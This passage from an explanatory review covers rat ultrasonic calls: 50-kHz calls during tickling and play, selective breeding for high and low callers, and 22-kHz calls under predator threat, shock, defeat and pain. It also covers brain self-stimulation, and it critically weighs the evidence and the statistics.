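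In the early experiments, rats usually started calling as soon as tickling began, but the rats in *Oxytocin facilitates human touch-induced play behavior in rats* avoided the hand on the first day and rarely called. They began calling by the fifth day and called more and more until the tenth. A single session with inexperienced rats could therefore measure their fear of people as much as their enjoyment of play. A rat's calling may also depend on what other rats have experienced. Bombail and colleagues kept tickled rats away from the rest of the colony for about two hours after each session, because they had seen calling rise markedly in untickled control rats when they didn't.

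More than 95% of the young rats in Panksepp and Burgdorf's early work called when tickled, but a few hardly did. Whole-body tickling tests of the same rats two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.57, so the first test accounted for about a third of the variation in the second. Tests on successive days typically had correlations above 0.75.

### Do rats want to be tickled?

A rat might call during tickling even if it dislikes being tickled. To find out whether tickling is rewarding, researchers need to test whether rats will approach it or work for it.

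In an early experiment, Panksepp and Burgdorf put young rats in one corner of a box and a hand in the opposite corner. A rat that came within two inches of the hand received 15 seconds of tickling. The average time to reach the hand fell from 19.2 seconds on the first trial to 6.9 on the fifth. The researchers describe no comparison group that was left alone after reaching the hand, so some of the drop may have occurred because the rats grew used to the box.

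Another experiment tested whether rats would learn to expect tickling. In one group, a coffee-scented hand followed each rat for 15 seconds and then tickled it. Over repeated trials, these rats called at the hand more and more before the tickling started. In a second group, the hand and the tickling came 15 seconds apart. These rats called at the hand more than untickled rats did but did not show the same clear learning. Tickling therefore made rats generally more inclined to call, and learning to associate the hand with tickling added to this effect.

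Tickling also seems to satisfy some of the desire for play. Pairs of young rats played less with each other after 15 minutes of tickling, while rats held snugly in a vibrating foam pillow instead did not. The pillow controlled for touch but not for exercise, so the tickled rats could have played less because they were tired.

Burgdorf and Panksepp (2001), in *Tickling induces reward in adolescent rats*, provided stronger evidence from three measures. Rats worked for tickling in an operant task, in which an animal must perform a response, such as pressing a lever, to get a reward. They approached quickly to be tickled, and rats that called more approached faster. They also spent more time where they had been tickled, which is called a *place preference*. Arousal could account for the link between calling and speed, but it does not easily explain the place preference, because arousal would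 not lead a rat to choose one place over another.

Rats living in company called less and approached more slowly than isolated rats, so their calls and behaviour changed together. Housing also changed the effect of the opioid blocker naloxone, which reduced calling in isolated rats but increased it in rats living in company, so testing only one group would lead to the wrong conclusion about the other.

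### Breeding rats that call more

If calling reflects a rat's general tendency to feel good, breeding for it should also change other behavior. In experiments from 2000, Panksepp and Burgdorf bred separate lines of high and low callers within four generations. Rats from the high line learned more quickly to work for tickling, avoided it less and played more.

Burgdorf, Panksepp and colleagues (2005), in *Breeding for 50-kHz positive affective vocalization in rats*, repeated the breeding from the start. They tickled isolated young rats for two minutes a day on four successive days, then bred those that called most together to form a high line and those that called least together to form a low line. They chose the parents of a third line at random. After five generations, the high line made more 50-kHz calls and fewer 22-kHz calls than the low line, but the low line did not yet differ from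 the random line in its 50-kHz calls.

By the fourteenth generation the differences were larger. Burgdorf, Panksepp and colleagues (2008), in *The Effects of Selective Breeding for Differential Rates of 50-kHz Ultrasonic Vocalizations*, found that the high line's additional calls were FM calls, although they had selected rats by total 50-kHz calls. Low-line rats made more 22-kHz calls during tickling than the random line. They also left more droppings (2.2 on average, compared with about 0.6), which is a common sign of fear in rats. So tickling does not reliably put every rat in a good state, and the calls helped to identify rats that responded badly.

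The researchers then ran tests that did not depend on calls. The results broadly supported their view, though not in every case:

| Test | Result | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Open arena | high line entered the centre more than the random line | yes, suggests less anxiety |
| Meeting another rat | low line spent less time in contact than the random line | yes |
| Weak sugar water or plain water | high line preferred sugar on more days than the random line, but drank similar amounts | weakly |
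| Defeat by an aggressive male | no difference between lines in 22-kHz calls | no |
| Forced swimming | low line floated less than the random line | unclear |

Many researchers treat floating as a sign of a depression-like state, so the swimming result could mean that the low line was less prone to depression. Burgdorf and colleagues favour another explanation, that these rats were too anxious to float. They also suggest that defeat may provoke so many 22-kHz calls in all rats that it hides any difference between the lines. Both of their explanations are reasonable, but they offered them after seeing the results.

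Having only one high line and one low line is also a problem, because genes unrelated to calling can become common by chance in a small breeding population and might explain why the lines behaved differently. Burgdorf and colleagues acknowledge this and partly checked for it. From 68 rats outside the breeding programme, they picked nine that called a lot when tickled and nine that called little. The high callers again entered the centre of the arena more often, so the link between calling and this behaviour does not depend on the breeding. They did not check the other differences between the lines in this way.

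### Which calls go with reward?

The most direct evidence for separating FM calls from flat ones comes from Burgdorf, Kroes and colleagues (2008), in *Ultrasonic vocalizations of rats (Rattus norvegicus) during mating, play, and aggression*. They made high-frequency recordings of rats mating, fighting, playing together and being tickled, and compared each type of call with what the rats did. Trills and step calls, both FM calls, increased with appetitive behaviour in mating, play and aggression, and with how rewarding the encounters were. Flat calls were unrelated to either. Calls at 22 kHz accompanied withdrawal and other aversive behaviour, even during play and mating.

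The distinction between flat and frequency-modulated (FM) calls helps explain the 50-kHz calls that rats make around fights. Burgdorf and Moskal (2009), in *Frequency modulated 50 kHz ultrasonic vocalizations reflect a positive emotional state*, note that most of these calls come before the fight begins and that the vast majority are flat. An attacker may also find starting a fight rewarding, in which case its FM calls would fit the view that such calls reflect positive feeling. To confirm that, researchers would need to know which rat made them.

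In their breeding work, Burgdorf and colleagues counted a call as flat if its pitch varied by less than 18 kHz. A 30-ms call that rises steadily by 10 kHz is flat by this rule but an upward ramp in Wright's scheme. Many of the inverted-U calls that rats make while eating chocolate could also count as flat. "Flat" calls could therefore seem unrelated to reward as a group even if one subtype is related to it.

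Burgdorf, Kroes and colleagues also let rats control playback of recorded calls. The rats chose to hear trills and avoided 22-kHz calls, but were neutral towards flat calls and tape hiss. Their neutral response to hiss shows that rats do not simply enjoy turning on any sound. The results fit the idea that trills are associated with good things, but they show how the hearer responds, and the caller could be in a different state. A lonely rat might seek out trills because they usually mean that a playmate is nearby. *Balancing consistency and flexibility* describes 50-kHz calls as both indicating positive states and helping rats coordinate their behaviour, and a rat could learn to like the calls because they are useful.

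Even if FM calls reflect a positive state, that state may not be pleasure in the ordinary sense. Burgdorf, Panksepp and Moskal (2010), in *Frequency-modulated 50 kHz ultrasonic vocalizations*, compare it to eager anticipation and euphoria and distinguish it from sensory pleasures such as eating. They do not accept that it is only a drive without positive feeling, noting that rats make fewer 50-kHz calls and more 22-kHz ones when they seek an expected reward that fails to arrive. A measure of drive alone should stay high while the rat keeps trying. This is a good argument against equating the calls with effort, but it does not establish how much the calls reveal about enjoyment once a reward has arrived.

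### Is it laughter?

*Nature* rejected Panksepp and Burgdorf's tickling experiments in 1997. One reviewer considered the work scientifically sound, while another called the idea interesting but the experiments "rather bad". Panksepp and Burgdorf continued to argue that rats laugh, and in 2003 they gave a dozen reasons in *"Laughing" rats and the evolutionary antecedents of human joy?*, treating the claim as a working hypothesis.

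Panksepp and Burgdorf compare these calls to laughter because of similarities between rats and children. Rats call and children laugh during rough play, and both are more ticklish in some places than others and quickly learn to respond to a hand that is about to tickle them. Playful rats tend to call more when tickled. Fear reduces calling. In the early experiments, Panksepp and Burgdorf mixed 30 mg of cat fur into the bedding of ten rats that were used to tickling, and their calling fell sharply. Bright light reduced it less, and mild hunger may have increased it slightly.

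The strongest version of the claim is that the calls and human laughter are *homologous*, meaning that rats and people inherited them from a common ancestor. The similarities do not establish this, because a play signal that rats might have evolved independently would probably also occur in play, depend on age and stop when a cat was near. Panksepp and Burgdorf accept that the calls could be a social signal unique to rodents. Brudzynski describes them as signals that keep animals in a playful mood. In support of this, *Crying With Laughter* (Bombail, Brown and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which rats that could not vocalise played less and swapped roles less than half as often. Human laughter may also help to keep play friendly, so this function does not rule out a common origin.

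For someone using the calls to assess a rat's state, whether a rat can call without enjoying itself matters more than whether the calls are homologous to human laughter. People often laugh when tickled even if they hate it. If tickling can make rats call in the same way, a high call count would not show that the rat was enjoying itself.

Pinning makes this a serious possibility. Bombail and colleagues note that Panksepp's original method used four to six pins in 15 seconds, or 16 to 24 a minute. During play, a pair of group-housed rats makes fewer than ten pins in five minutes, or fewer than two a minute. A playing rat also usually chooses to roll onto its back as a defence, whereas the experimenter turns a tickled rat over by force.

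Rats call often when a hand pins them during tickling, but less when another rat pins them during play. Within play, Kisko and colleagues recorded more calls during wrestling and chasing than during pinning, and in other work, rats called more when pinning a partner than when being pinned. If calls simply reflected enjoyment, these results would suggest that rats enjoy being pinned by a hand more than by a playmate. The comparison is imperfect because the hand also tickles the belly, which a playmate does not. Still, the results give a reason to suspect that vigorous tickling partly forces the calls.

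Bombail and colleagues' 2025 experiment varied the pinning directly. They randomly assigned pairs of young rats, 128 animals in all, to playful handling with no pins, one pin or four pins in a 30-second session, or to a hand resting still against the side of the arena. Each rat had six sessions. The average numbers of 50-kHz calls per minute were:

| Treatment | Calls per minute |
|---|---|
| Still hand | 79 |
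| Handling, no pins | 147 |
| Handling, one pin | 170 |
| Handling, four pins | 146 |

Tickling without pins was enough to increase calling. In males, the number of pins made no significant difference. Females called more with one pin than with four, and with four pins they did not call significantly more than females given only a still hand. The researchers had predicted that less pinning would make rats respond more alike, but it did not.

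The researchers conclude that females prefer tickling with little pinning. But they inferred this preference from the calls, as the rats never chose between treatments. The experiment does count against the idea that more pinning always forces out more calls. It cannot show whether the remaining calls reflect enjoyment, because it uses the calls to measure enjoyment. That requires an independent test, such as the affective bias test, which checks whether rats later favour something they associate with tickling.

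Panksepp and Burgdorf recognized from the start that laughter can occur without joy, as it does in some people with neurological disorders who laugh uncontrollably and find it distressing. They suggested that calls made in expectation of tickling may be a better guide to joy than calls made during it. Calls made in the pauses between bouts of tickling are less likely to be a reflex, because nobody is touching the rat. But these are also the calls that best fit wanting, so they may reflect a desire to be tickled rather than joy.

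### Tickling a rat bred as a model of depression

Researchers now use tickling to compare strains of rat, including those meant to model psychiatric illness. The Flinders Sensitive Line is an inbred strain with features resembling depression, such as disturbed sleep and more floating in the forced swim test. If these rats also had *anhedonia*, a reduced capacity for pleasure, they should make fewer calls than other rats when tickled.

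Kai, Parada Iglesias and colleagues (2025), in *Ultrasonic vocalisations in the Flinders Sensitive Line rat*, tested 27 males of this line, 24 of the related Flinders Resistant Line and 23 ordinary Sprague Dawley rats. All lived alone from weaning at 21 days. The researchers tickled some of each strain every day for six weeks and gave others a light touch on the back. The tickler did not know each rat's strain.

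Tickled rats called more than lightly touched ones. On day 23, when calling was highest, tickled Sensitive rats called more than either comparison strain. They also made a larger share of flat/trill combinations, an FM type that lightly touched rats did not make. The strains did not differ in how much they called after a light touch, so handling alone does not explain the Sensitive rats' extra calls.

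Kai and colleagues conclude that these young rats are unusually sensitive to reward, not anhedonic. That would fit earlier, mixed evidence about pleasure in this strain, including one report that anhedonia appeared only after stress. But rats in other models of depression have called less than normal when tickled, and the researchers had expected the calls to reflect this strain's depressive features. The opposite result could mean that the strain is a poor model of anhedonia, as the researchers propose, or that the calls are a poor measure of it. The experiment included no other test of reward that could show which explanation is right.

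The result is also harder to interpret because the rats lived alone. Isolation makes rats call more when tickled, and Kai and colleagues suggest that it may have stressed the Sensitive rats and so increased their calling. These rats would have called more if they enjoyed tickling more, were more aroused by it or missed company more, so the higher count can't distinguish between these explanations.

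Calling was also less consistent in the Sensitive rats. A rat's calling on one day predicted its calling on later days from day 6 in the Sprague Dawley rats and from day 13 in the Resistant rats, but never in the Sensitive rats. One session would therefore be a poor basis for judging how an individual Sensitive rat generally responds to tickling. Kai and colleagues could not classify 26% of the calls they examined, compared with about 8% in Wright's work. They also found that 40 of the 74 rats made calls that were too low to count as 50-kHz calls but too short or too variable to count as 22-kHz ones. They thought these might be leftovers of infant calling and excluded them.

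Giving the three strains the tests that Burgdorf and Panksepp used in 2001 would help show whether the Sensitive rats' additional calls reflect greater reward. They probably do if these rats also work harder for tickling and more strongly prefer the place where it happened. If the rats call more but work no harder, arousal or isolation would be the more likely explanation.

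## Calls during threat and pain

If 22-kHz calls reflect negative affect in general, they should follow very different unpleasant events. Cats, electric shocks, lost fights and puffs of air can all provoke them, although many rats stay silent. Painful injuries have much less consistent effects.

### A cat near the burrow

In the 1991 experiment by Blanchard and colleagues, groups of three male and two female rats had an open area connected to burrows that the researchers could see into. When a cat appeared in the open area, the rats retreated to the burrows and called at 18 to 24 kHz. They called at high levels while the cat was there and for 30 minutes after it had gone, which suggests that the calls reflect a lasting state. The rats behaved very differently towards a stuffed toy cat, so the calls were not just a response to a new object.

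Lone rats hardly called when they met a cat in an open area of similar size. The researchers also tested lone rats in an apparatus with an escape chamber, in case rats need somewhere safe to call from, but these rats did not call either. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that familiar company greatly increases calling, but company was not the only difference, because the lone rats also lacked a burrow system. A lone rat is probably at least as frightened of a cat as a rat with companions, so counting calls would wrongly suggest that it was less frightened.

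How close the predator is may also matter. Brudzynski distinguishes anxiety, a lasting response to an uncertain threat, from fear, a brief response to an immediate one, and argues that 22-kHz calls express only anxiety. A rat makes these calls when a cat is some way off or out of sight, but when the cat is about to strike, the rat is silent or squeals audibly at it. If this is right, a rat might stop making 22-kHz calls because its situation has become worse.

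The smell of a predator alone can make rats call. Brudzynski describes an experiment in which rats sat in a protective tube inside other animals' cages. They called reliably at the smell of a cat, a little at the smell of a snake and not at all at the smell of a ferret, even though ferrets are dangerous to rats. In *Predator odour but not TMT induces 22-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations in rats*, fox and lion urine made only a few rats call. TMT, a synthetic fox odour, produced defensive behaviour but no calls. Rats usually start calling minutes after a threat appears, often when they are already freezing, so a short recording can miss the calls.

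### Shock and the sound that predicts it

Electric shock lets an experimenter control the strength and timing of a threat. Laine and colleagues put 67 male and 67 female rats in separate soundproofed chambers. After five quiet minutes, each rat heard seven 30-second tones, 90 to 330 seconds apart, each ending with a half-second foot shock. Each rat received shocks of only one strength. The researchers counted a sound as an alarm call if it lasted at least 70 ms, had a main pitch of 30 kHz or less and varied in pitch by no more than 10 kHz.

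The proportion of rats that gave at least one alarm call was highest with the strongest shock:

| Shock strength | Males that called | Females that called |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 milliamps (mA) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 0.5 mA | 26 of 33 (79%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| 1 mA | 12 of 13 (92%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |

The differences between shock strengths were significant in females and narrowly missed significance in males ($p = 0.054$). Another 25 rats heard the tones without shocks, and none gave an alarm call. This is good evidence that a strange chamber and a tone are not enough to provoke the calls, although with only 25 rats the true rate of calling could be as high as about 11%.

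Rats responded immediately to the shock itself with short calls that spanned the audible and ultrasonic ranges, and made most of these at the highest shock strength. The 22-kHz calls typically began only after the second shock and continued between shocks, so they look more like a response to the danger of another shock than a direct reaction to being hurt.

To test the role of prediction, Laine and colleagues gave 34 more rats tones that ended in shocks and 32 rats the same tones and shocks at separate times. The two groups made similar numbers of short calls at the moment of shock. But rats in the second group typically started making alarm calls one shock later, and they made fewer overall. This supports a link between alarm calls and learning what to expect. It fits less well with the idea that uncertainty drives the calls, because the second group made fewer alarm calls even though its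 shocks were harder to predict.

Rats also called when no shock came. The researchers took 20 males and 20 females that had learned to associate a tone with a shock and played them 20 tones without shocks the next day, in a chamber with a different floor, smell and lighting. The rats gave fewer alarm calls than during training. On the third day, they heard three more tones, and 12 males and three females still called. These rats had received no shocks for two days, so they were not responding to present pain.

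A search limited to low-pitched calls can miss part of the response to shock. Olszyński and colleagues found long calls at a much higher pitch in 53 of 84 shock-trained rats of the common Wistar strain.

### Defeat, air puffs and unfamiliar hands

To study defeat, researchers put a rat into the home cage of another, which usually attacks it. According to Brudzynski, the intruder at first gives mostly 50-kHz calls, then switches to 22-kHz calls once it has lost. This is useful evidence because the rat, cage and opponent stay the same while the calls change. However, the intruder probably also moves less after losing, so the switch could reflect lower activity rather than negative feeling.

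A defeated rat may also call to prevent further attacks. Brudzynski notes that a smaller rat can start giving 22-kHz calls as soon as it faces a dominant one. But attackers were no more aggressive towards rats that researchers had surgically silenced, which is evidence that the calls aren't needed to restrain attackers. If calling does help appease an opponent, a rat might call more in front of a dominant rat than in another situation that feels just as bad.

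A puff of air directed at a rat, which feels a sudden touch and hears a hiss, provokes 22-kHz calls without a predator, an opponent or an injury. Researchers have usually tested one rat at a time. *Effect of Estrous Cycle on Behavior of Females in Rodent Tests* lists mild restraint, forced swimming and a shadow looming overhead as other provocations. Because these events involve different senses and movements, the calls are unlikely to be a reflex to one kind of stimulus. But most of these events are sudden or inescapable threats, so they provide weaker evidence about quieter negative states, such as boredom.

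Contact with an unfamiliar person can also make a rat call, so in any experiment where someone holds the rat, the calls may be a response to the handler. Researchers can reduce this problem by handling the rats beforehand, as Laine and colleagues did on two days, and by recording rats that are handled but not shocked or injured.

### Long and short calls

Brudzynski concluded in a 2001 review, *Pharmacological and behavioral characteristics of 22 kHz alarm calls in rats*, that the alarm message depends on a call being both long and constant in pitch. Researchers usually separate long 22-kHz calls from short ones at 300 ms. In the 2021 review, Brudzynski suggested that long calls signal danger outside the rat, while short calls express discomfort or frustration without an outside threat. Brudzynski based this on the situations in which rats made each type: very long calls when they met a predator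 or felt an air puff, and many short ones during drug withdrawal.

Short and long calls are easy to tell apart by duration, but the proposed difference in their meaning is much less certain. Researchers recorded calls of 10 to 500 ms during withdrawal, a range that includes both short and long calls. *Relaying Aversive Ultrasonic Alarm Calls Depends on Previous Experience* describes short calls from rats that heard a sound warning of a shock, and almost none from rats that had no warning. Under the proposal, the warned rats should have made long calls, because a coming shock is an outside danger. Males also make long calls when there is no danger, both after mating and when a barrier keeps them from a female they can smell and hear.

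Some short 22-kHz calls might not express negative feeling. Brudzynski describes an experiment in which rats could switch off a light for five seconds by poking their noses into holes. They poked more, and gave more short calls of about 10 to 20 ms while doing so, than rats whose lights went on and off regardless of what they did. Brudzynski thinks these calls may accompany exploration, but acknowledges that researchers have not established what short calls are for.

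Dividing calls into short and long is therefore a reasonable way to describe recordings but a weak basis for telling fear from discomfort. Researchers still need to report call duration. Laine and colleagues used a minimum duration of 70 ms, which grouped many short calls with long ones, so their results do not show how shock affects each type.

### Does pain make rats call?

Some of the clearest increases in calling come from rats with arthritis. Naito, Okumura and colleagues (2006), in *Ultrasonic Vocalization Response Elicited in Adjuvant-induced Arthritic Rats*, induced severe inflammation in rats' joints and then had each rat meet a healthy one. The arthritic rats called more at 22 to 28 kHz than healthy rats in the same test. The anti-inflammatory painkillers piroxicam, rofecoxib and ketoprofen reduced their calling. Naito and Inoue (2008), in *Quantitative Analysis of the Ultrasonic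 Vocalization Responses Elicited in Adjuvant-Induced Arthritic Rats*, found that higher doses of ketoprofen or morphine reduced it further.

Pressing on an injury can also provoke calls. In *Techniques for assessing knee joint pain in arthritis*, researchers pressed rats' knees for 15 seconds before and after inducing arthritis. Six hours after the arthritis began, the rats spent more time making both audible and ultrasonic calls during the pressing than they had before it.

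Wallace, Norbury and Rice (2005), in *Ultrasound vocalisation by rodents does not correlate with behavioural measures*, counted 22-kHz calls in rodents with inflammation, pain in the internal organs or nerve damage, both with and without painful stimulation. The calls were not associated with other signs of pain, such as withdrawing a limb, in any of the three conditions. The researchers concluded that the calls were not a useful measure of pain.

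Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What do ultrasound vocalizations really mean in rats*, found that rats in pain generally gave fewer calls than healthy rats, in both the 22-kHz and the 50-kHz range. To cause pain, they injected bee venom, formalin or an inflammatory mixture into a hind paw, injected acetic acid into the abdomen, or cut two branches of a nerve in the leg. They then recorded each rat alone for 30 minutes without touching it. Each group had eight males.

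The 22-kHz calls in this experiment were almost all short. Only five of 88 males gave any long ones. All five were among the 62 rats in pain, and none were among the 26 healthy rats, which might suggest that pain makes long calls more likely. But if pain made no difference, all five would still be in the larger group about 17% of the time:

$$\frac{\binom{62}{5}}{\binom{88}{5}} \approx 0.17$$

Painkillers also had the opposite effect to that seen in the arthritis experiments. Numbing the paw with lidocaine before injecting venom or the inflammatory mixture kept the rats' calling at normal levels. The nerve-pain drugs gabapentin and amitriptyline restored calling in rats with nerve damage. A researcher screening drugs with 22-kHz calls would therefore look for less calling in Naito and colleagues' test and more calling in Yu and colleagues' test.

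A painkiller's effect on rats' calls also depends on the drug and the source of pain. *Effect of Analgesics on Audible and Ultrasonic Pain-Induced Vocalization in the Rat* reports that aspirin and amitriptyline did not change rats' vocal response to brief shocks, while morphine reduced their audible cries and affected the loudness of their ultrasonic calls. A drug that doesn't change the response to shocks might still relieve another kind of pain.

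Yu and colleagues' result may partly reflect movement. Their detector registered sounds above a set loudness in two frequency bands. If it also counted some noise from the rats moving around, injured rats would seem to call less because they moved less. Healthy rats produced the most detections in the first five minutes, when they were probably exploring. Painkillers would restore movement as well as calling, so the drug results do not rule out this explanation. Recording movement at the same time and checking the detections by eye would help settle the question.

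### Pain, fear of pain or the test itself

Yu and colleagues suggest that the conflicting results depend on whether anyone touches the rat. A person with an injury may be quiet and withdrawn but cry out when someone presses on it. These experiments fit this explanation fairly well, since calling increased when researchers pressed inflamed knees or gave arthritic rats a companion that might bump into them. Wallace and colleagues' results are an exception, because their experiments also included painful stimulation.

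Touching an injury both causes pain and warns of more, so it does not separate pain from fear. *Fear Extinction-Based Inter-Individual and Sex Differences* provides a better comparison. The researchers first measured how well rats unlearned a fear, then pressed hard on a hind paw for ten seconds. Rats that unlearned the fear slowly vocalised more than those that unlearned it easily, with or without nerve damage, but the two groups' pain reflexes did not differ. The slower rats seem to have had a stronger emotional response to the same pressure without being more sensitive to it.

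Rats can also give 22-kHz calls in response to another rat's pain. In *Audible pain squeaks can mediate emotional contagion across pre-exposed rats*, researchers played recorded squeaks to rats that were not being hurt. The rats called more when they heard real squeaks than when they heard scrambled versions. Together with the calls during harmless tones and air puffs, this shows that a rat doesn't have to be in pain at the time to give 22-kHz calls.

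Brudzynski argues that 22-kHz calls express the anxiety that accompanies pain, not the pain itself. This would explain why shocked rats call between shocks. Acute pain can also silence rats, and Brudzynski has proposed that this happens because their anxiety becomes too great. But if anxiety can both increase and reduce calling, this account can fit almost any result unless researchers measure anxiety by something other than the calls.

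The test setting also affects how much rats call. Healthy rats in Naito and colleagues' experiment called when they met another rat, so some of the arthritic rats' calls probably had nothing to do with their joints. *Preclinical Neuropathic Pain Assessment* notes criticism that alarm calls are not specific to pain, because handling, anxiety and the expectation of unpleasant events can all provoke them. Kurejova, Nattenmüller and colleagues (2010), in *An improved behavioural assay demonstrates that ultrasound vocalizations constitute a reliable indicator*, attribute many of the inconsistent findings to new surroundings, fear and restraint. They found more calls in mice with cancer pain or nerve damage when they repeatedly recorded the animals moving freely. Mice and rats make different calls, however, so this does not show that the method would work with rats' 22-kHz calls.

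The effects of painkillers do not identify the cause either. If ketoprofen makes an arthritic rat's joints hurt less, the rat also has less to fear from a companion. Morphine's effects are even harder to interpret, because it also reduces ultrasonic calling by rats that intrude on another rat's territory. A more direct test would be to train arthritic rats to expect a press on the knee after a tone. Calls that began during the tone would reflect expected pain. Giving a painkiller only after the rats had learned the association would show how much their calling still depended on the pain itself.

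Current evidence suggests that fear of further pain is the main cause of long 22-kHz calls, and that ongoing pain has a weaker and less predictable effect. A laboratory that used these calls to monitor resting rats after surgery could therefore easily miss animals in pain.

### Why silence is not evidence of comfort

Many rats never give a 22-kHz call even when researchers shock them repeatedly, though the proportion varies greatly between experiments. *Observational Fear Learning in Rats* recorded rats that received shocks in front of others. *Individual Differences in Conditioned Fear and Extinction in Female Rats* compared two groups of females that differed in how they unlearned fear. *Predictability and heritability of individual differences in fear learning* tested 231 rats from lines bred to unlearn fear slowly or quickly, or bred without selection.

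| Source | Rats | Proportion that gave 22-kHz calls |
|---|---|---|
| *Observational Fear Learning in Rats* | shocked in front of others | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| *Individual Differences in Conditioned Fear and Extinction in Female Rats* | two groups of females, during fear learning | 43% and 57% |
| *Predictability and heritability of individual differences in fear learning* | unselected line | 6 of 20 males (30%); 2 of 19 females (11%) |
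| *Predictability and heritability of individual differences in fear learning* | slow to unlearn fear | 11 of 48 males (23%); 4 of 50 females (8%) |
| *Predictability and heritability of individual differences in fear learning* | quick to unlearn fear | 2 of 39 males (5%); 2 of 55 females (4%) |

The experiments used different procedures and rules for counting callers, so the table is not an estimate of how common silence is among rats in general. It does show that a laboratory cannot assume another laboratory's sensitivity figure applies to its own tests.

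A call can still be strong evidence that a rat is frightened when silence is only weak evidence that it isn't. In the first experiment in the table, 14 of the 18 shocked rats gave 22-kHz calls, but only one of the 36 unshocked rats did. The likelihood ratio for a call, comparing shocked with unshocked rats, is therefore $(14/18)/(1/36) = 28$. But if only 30% of frightened rats call, as in the unselected males, and 5% of undisturbed rats do, the ratio for silence is $0.70/0.95$, or about 0.74. Silence would then lower a 50% chance that a rat is frightened only to 42%.

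Silent rats might be less afraid, and there is some evidence for this in males. In Laine and colleagues' experiment, males that never gave an alarm call froze much less than those that did. Silent females, however, froze about as much as females that called. *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* reports that rats with damage to this small region deep in the brain froze as much as other rats after shocks but gave fewer 22-kHz calls.

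Stillness is also an imperfect measure of fear, because a still, silent rat may be asleep. Some of Laine and colleagues' rats fell asleep while hearing tones without shocks, and the motion-tracking software could not distinguish sleep from freezing, so trained observers had to score these recordings by eye.

Social relationships may also affect whether a frightened rat calls. In *Dominance status predicts social fear transmission in laboratory rats*, most rats never gave 22-kHz calls. Rats that had learned to fear a cue seemed to call more in front of a companion if the two had a friendly, playful relationship. This was a correlation, but it suggests that equally frightened rats could call or stay silent depending on their relationship with the companion.

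### One stimulus, two kinds of call

The same event can provoke either type of call, depending on the rat's state beforehand. Burgdorf, Panksepp and Moskal (2018) report in *Rat 22-kHz Ultrasonic Vocalizations as a Measure of Emotional Set Point* that earlier exposure to reward or stress changes whether a rat responds with 50-kHz or 22-kHz calls. Yu and colleagues cite work in which tickling produced 50-kHz calls during rats' waking hours but 22-kHz calls when it disturbed them during their usual sleeping hours. Brudzynski describes an experiment in which restraining rats before tickling reduced their 50-kHz calls.

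Rats can also change the type of call they make during a single encounter. Burgdorf and colleagues found that rats typically switch from 50-kHz to 22-kHz calls during long social interactions, as they stop approaching each other and begin to withdraw. Something similar happens with non-social stimuli. The researchers therefore propose that 22-kHz calls mark the change from approach to avoidance, as well as exposure to something unpleasant from the start. Averaging calls over a whole session could hide this change, so researchers need to record when each call occurs.

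These findings support using calls to measure a rat's own response, because an experimenter cannot assume that tickling is always pleasant. They also create a risk of circular reasoning. A researcher could say that a tickled rat was in a bad state if it gave 22-kHz calls and in a good state if it gave 50-kHz calls, so no result could count against the measure. Researchers can avoid this by first changing the rat's state, for example with stress or reward, and predicting which calls will follow. They can then check whether rats that switch to 22-kHz calls also stop approaching the hand.

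## Testing the calls by stimulating, damaging and silencing parts of the brain

An experimenter who tests the calls with play, tickling or threat has to assume how the rat feels about the event. Electrical stimulation of the brain requires fewer assumptions, because the rat can show whether it wants more. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a weak current into certain parts of their own brains, a behavior researchers call *self-stimulation*. Olds later showed that rats preferred this stimulation to eating or mating, according to *Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations in Associative Learning Tasks* (Walkey, 2025).

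If 50-kHz calls mark reward, a rat should press a lever to switch on any electrode that makes it call, and an electrode it ignores should not make it call. This prediction could easily fail, because current might also trigger calls by reaching the neurons that control the larynx or by agitating the rat, whether or not the stimulation was rewarding.

### Matching calls to self-stimulation

Burgdorf, Wood and colleagues (2007), in *Neurobiology of 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations in rats*, tested the prediction in 47 adult female rats with electrodes in brain regions already linked to reward. The researchers first raised the current in steps of 5 microamps until the rat called, turned or started to eat. They then repeated the stimulation four times and looked for the same response at least three times. In separate sessions, the rat could press a lever to receive a burst of current lasting up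 to half a second. A rat counted as self-stimulating if it pressed at least three times a minute, compared with a background rate of about 0.4.

All 26 rats that called repeatably when stimulated also self-stimulated. Of all the self-stimulating rats, 81% called repeatably, and none of the other rats did. These figures imply the following table:

| | Called repeatably | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
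| Self-stimulated | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Did not self-stimulate | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 26 | 21 | 47 |

A chi-square test measures how far such counts depart from what we would expect if calling and self-stimulation were unrelated. For this table it gives

$$\chi^2=\frac{47\,(26\times 15-6\times 0)^2}{32\times 15\times 26\times 21}\approx 27.28$$

which matches the published value. Chance alone would produce a departure this large less than once in 10,000 experiments.

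If self-stimulation is the standard for reward, the sensitivity of the calls is 26/32, or 81%. Their specificity looks perfect, because all 15 rats that did not self-stimulate also failed to call repeatably. But 15 rats are too few to rule out occasional false positives. Suppose unrewarding stimulation really makes a proportion $f$ of rats call. The chance that none of the 15 would do so is $(1-f)^{15}$, which falls to 5% when

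$$f=1-0.05^{1/15}\approx 0.18$$

So the data are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 18%. Even at that rate, the likelihood ratio for a call would be 0.81/0.18, or about 4.5, and a call would raise the probability that the stimulation was rewarding from 50% to 82%. Silence is also more informative here than after a shock. At the same false-positive rate, it would lower the probability from 50% to about 19%.

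The electrodes were in regions linked to reward, so the 15 rats that did not press the lever may mostly have felt little or nothing. The results therefore show that the calls can distinguish rewarding from unrewarding current, but not that they can distinguish rewarding current from current that is unpleasant and equally arousing. Testing that would require stimulating sites where rats work to switch the current off. Walkey cites a 1958 experiment by Bower and Miller in which stimulating a single site could reward or punish a rat, depending on the conditions. Recording calls under both conditions would be a particularly good test because the rat and the electrode would stay the same.

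The researchers also could not record calls while the rats pressed the lever, because the lever and the stimulator were too noisy. The experiment therefore links calling and self-stimulation across electrodes, but does not show that a rat calls while rewarding itself.

The sites that evoked calls formed a recognisable circuit. They included the *ventral tegmental area*, a midbrain region with many neurons that release the chemical dopamine, and the *nucleus accumbens*, a forebrain region to which many of those neurons connect. Others were in the prefrontal cortex, the lateral hypothalamus and the raphe, in the brainstem. Earlier researchers had found that rats self-stimulate most vigorously in these areas. Burgdorf and colleagues also cite work by Jürgens on squirrel monkeys, which tended to self-stimulate at sites that evoked trilling calls. This makes the match less likely to be peculiar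 to rats.

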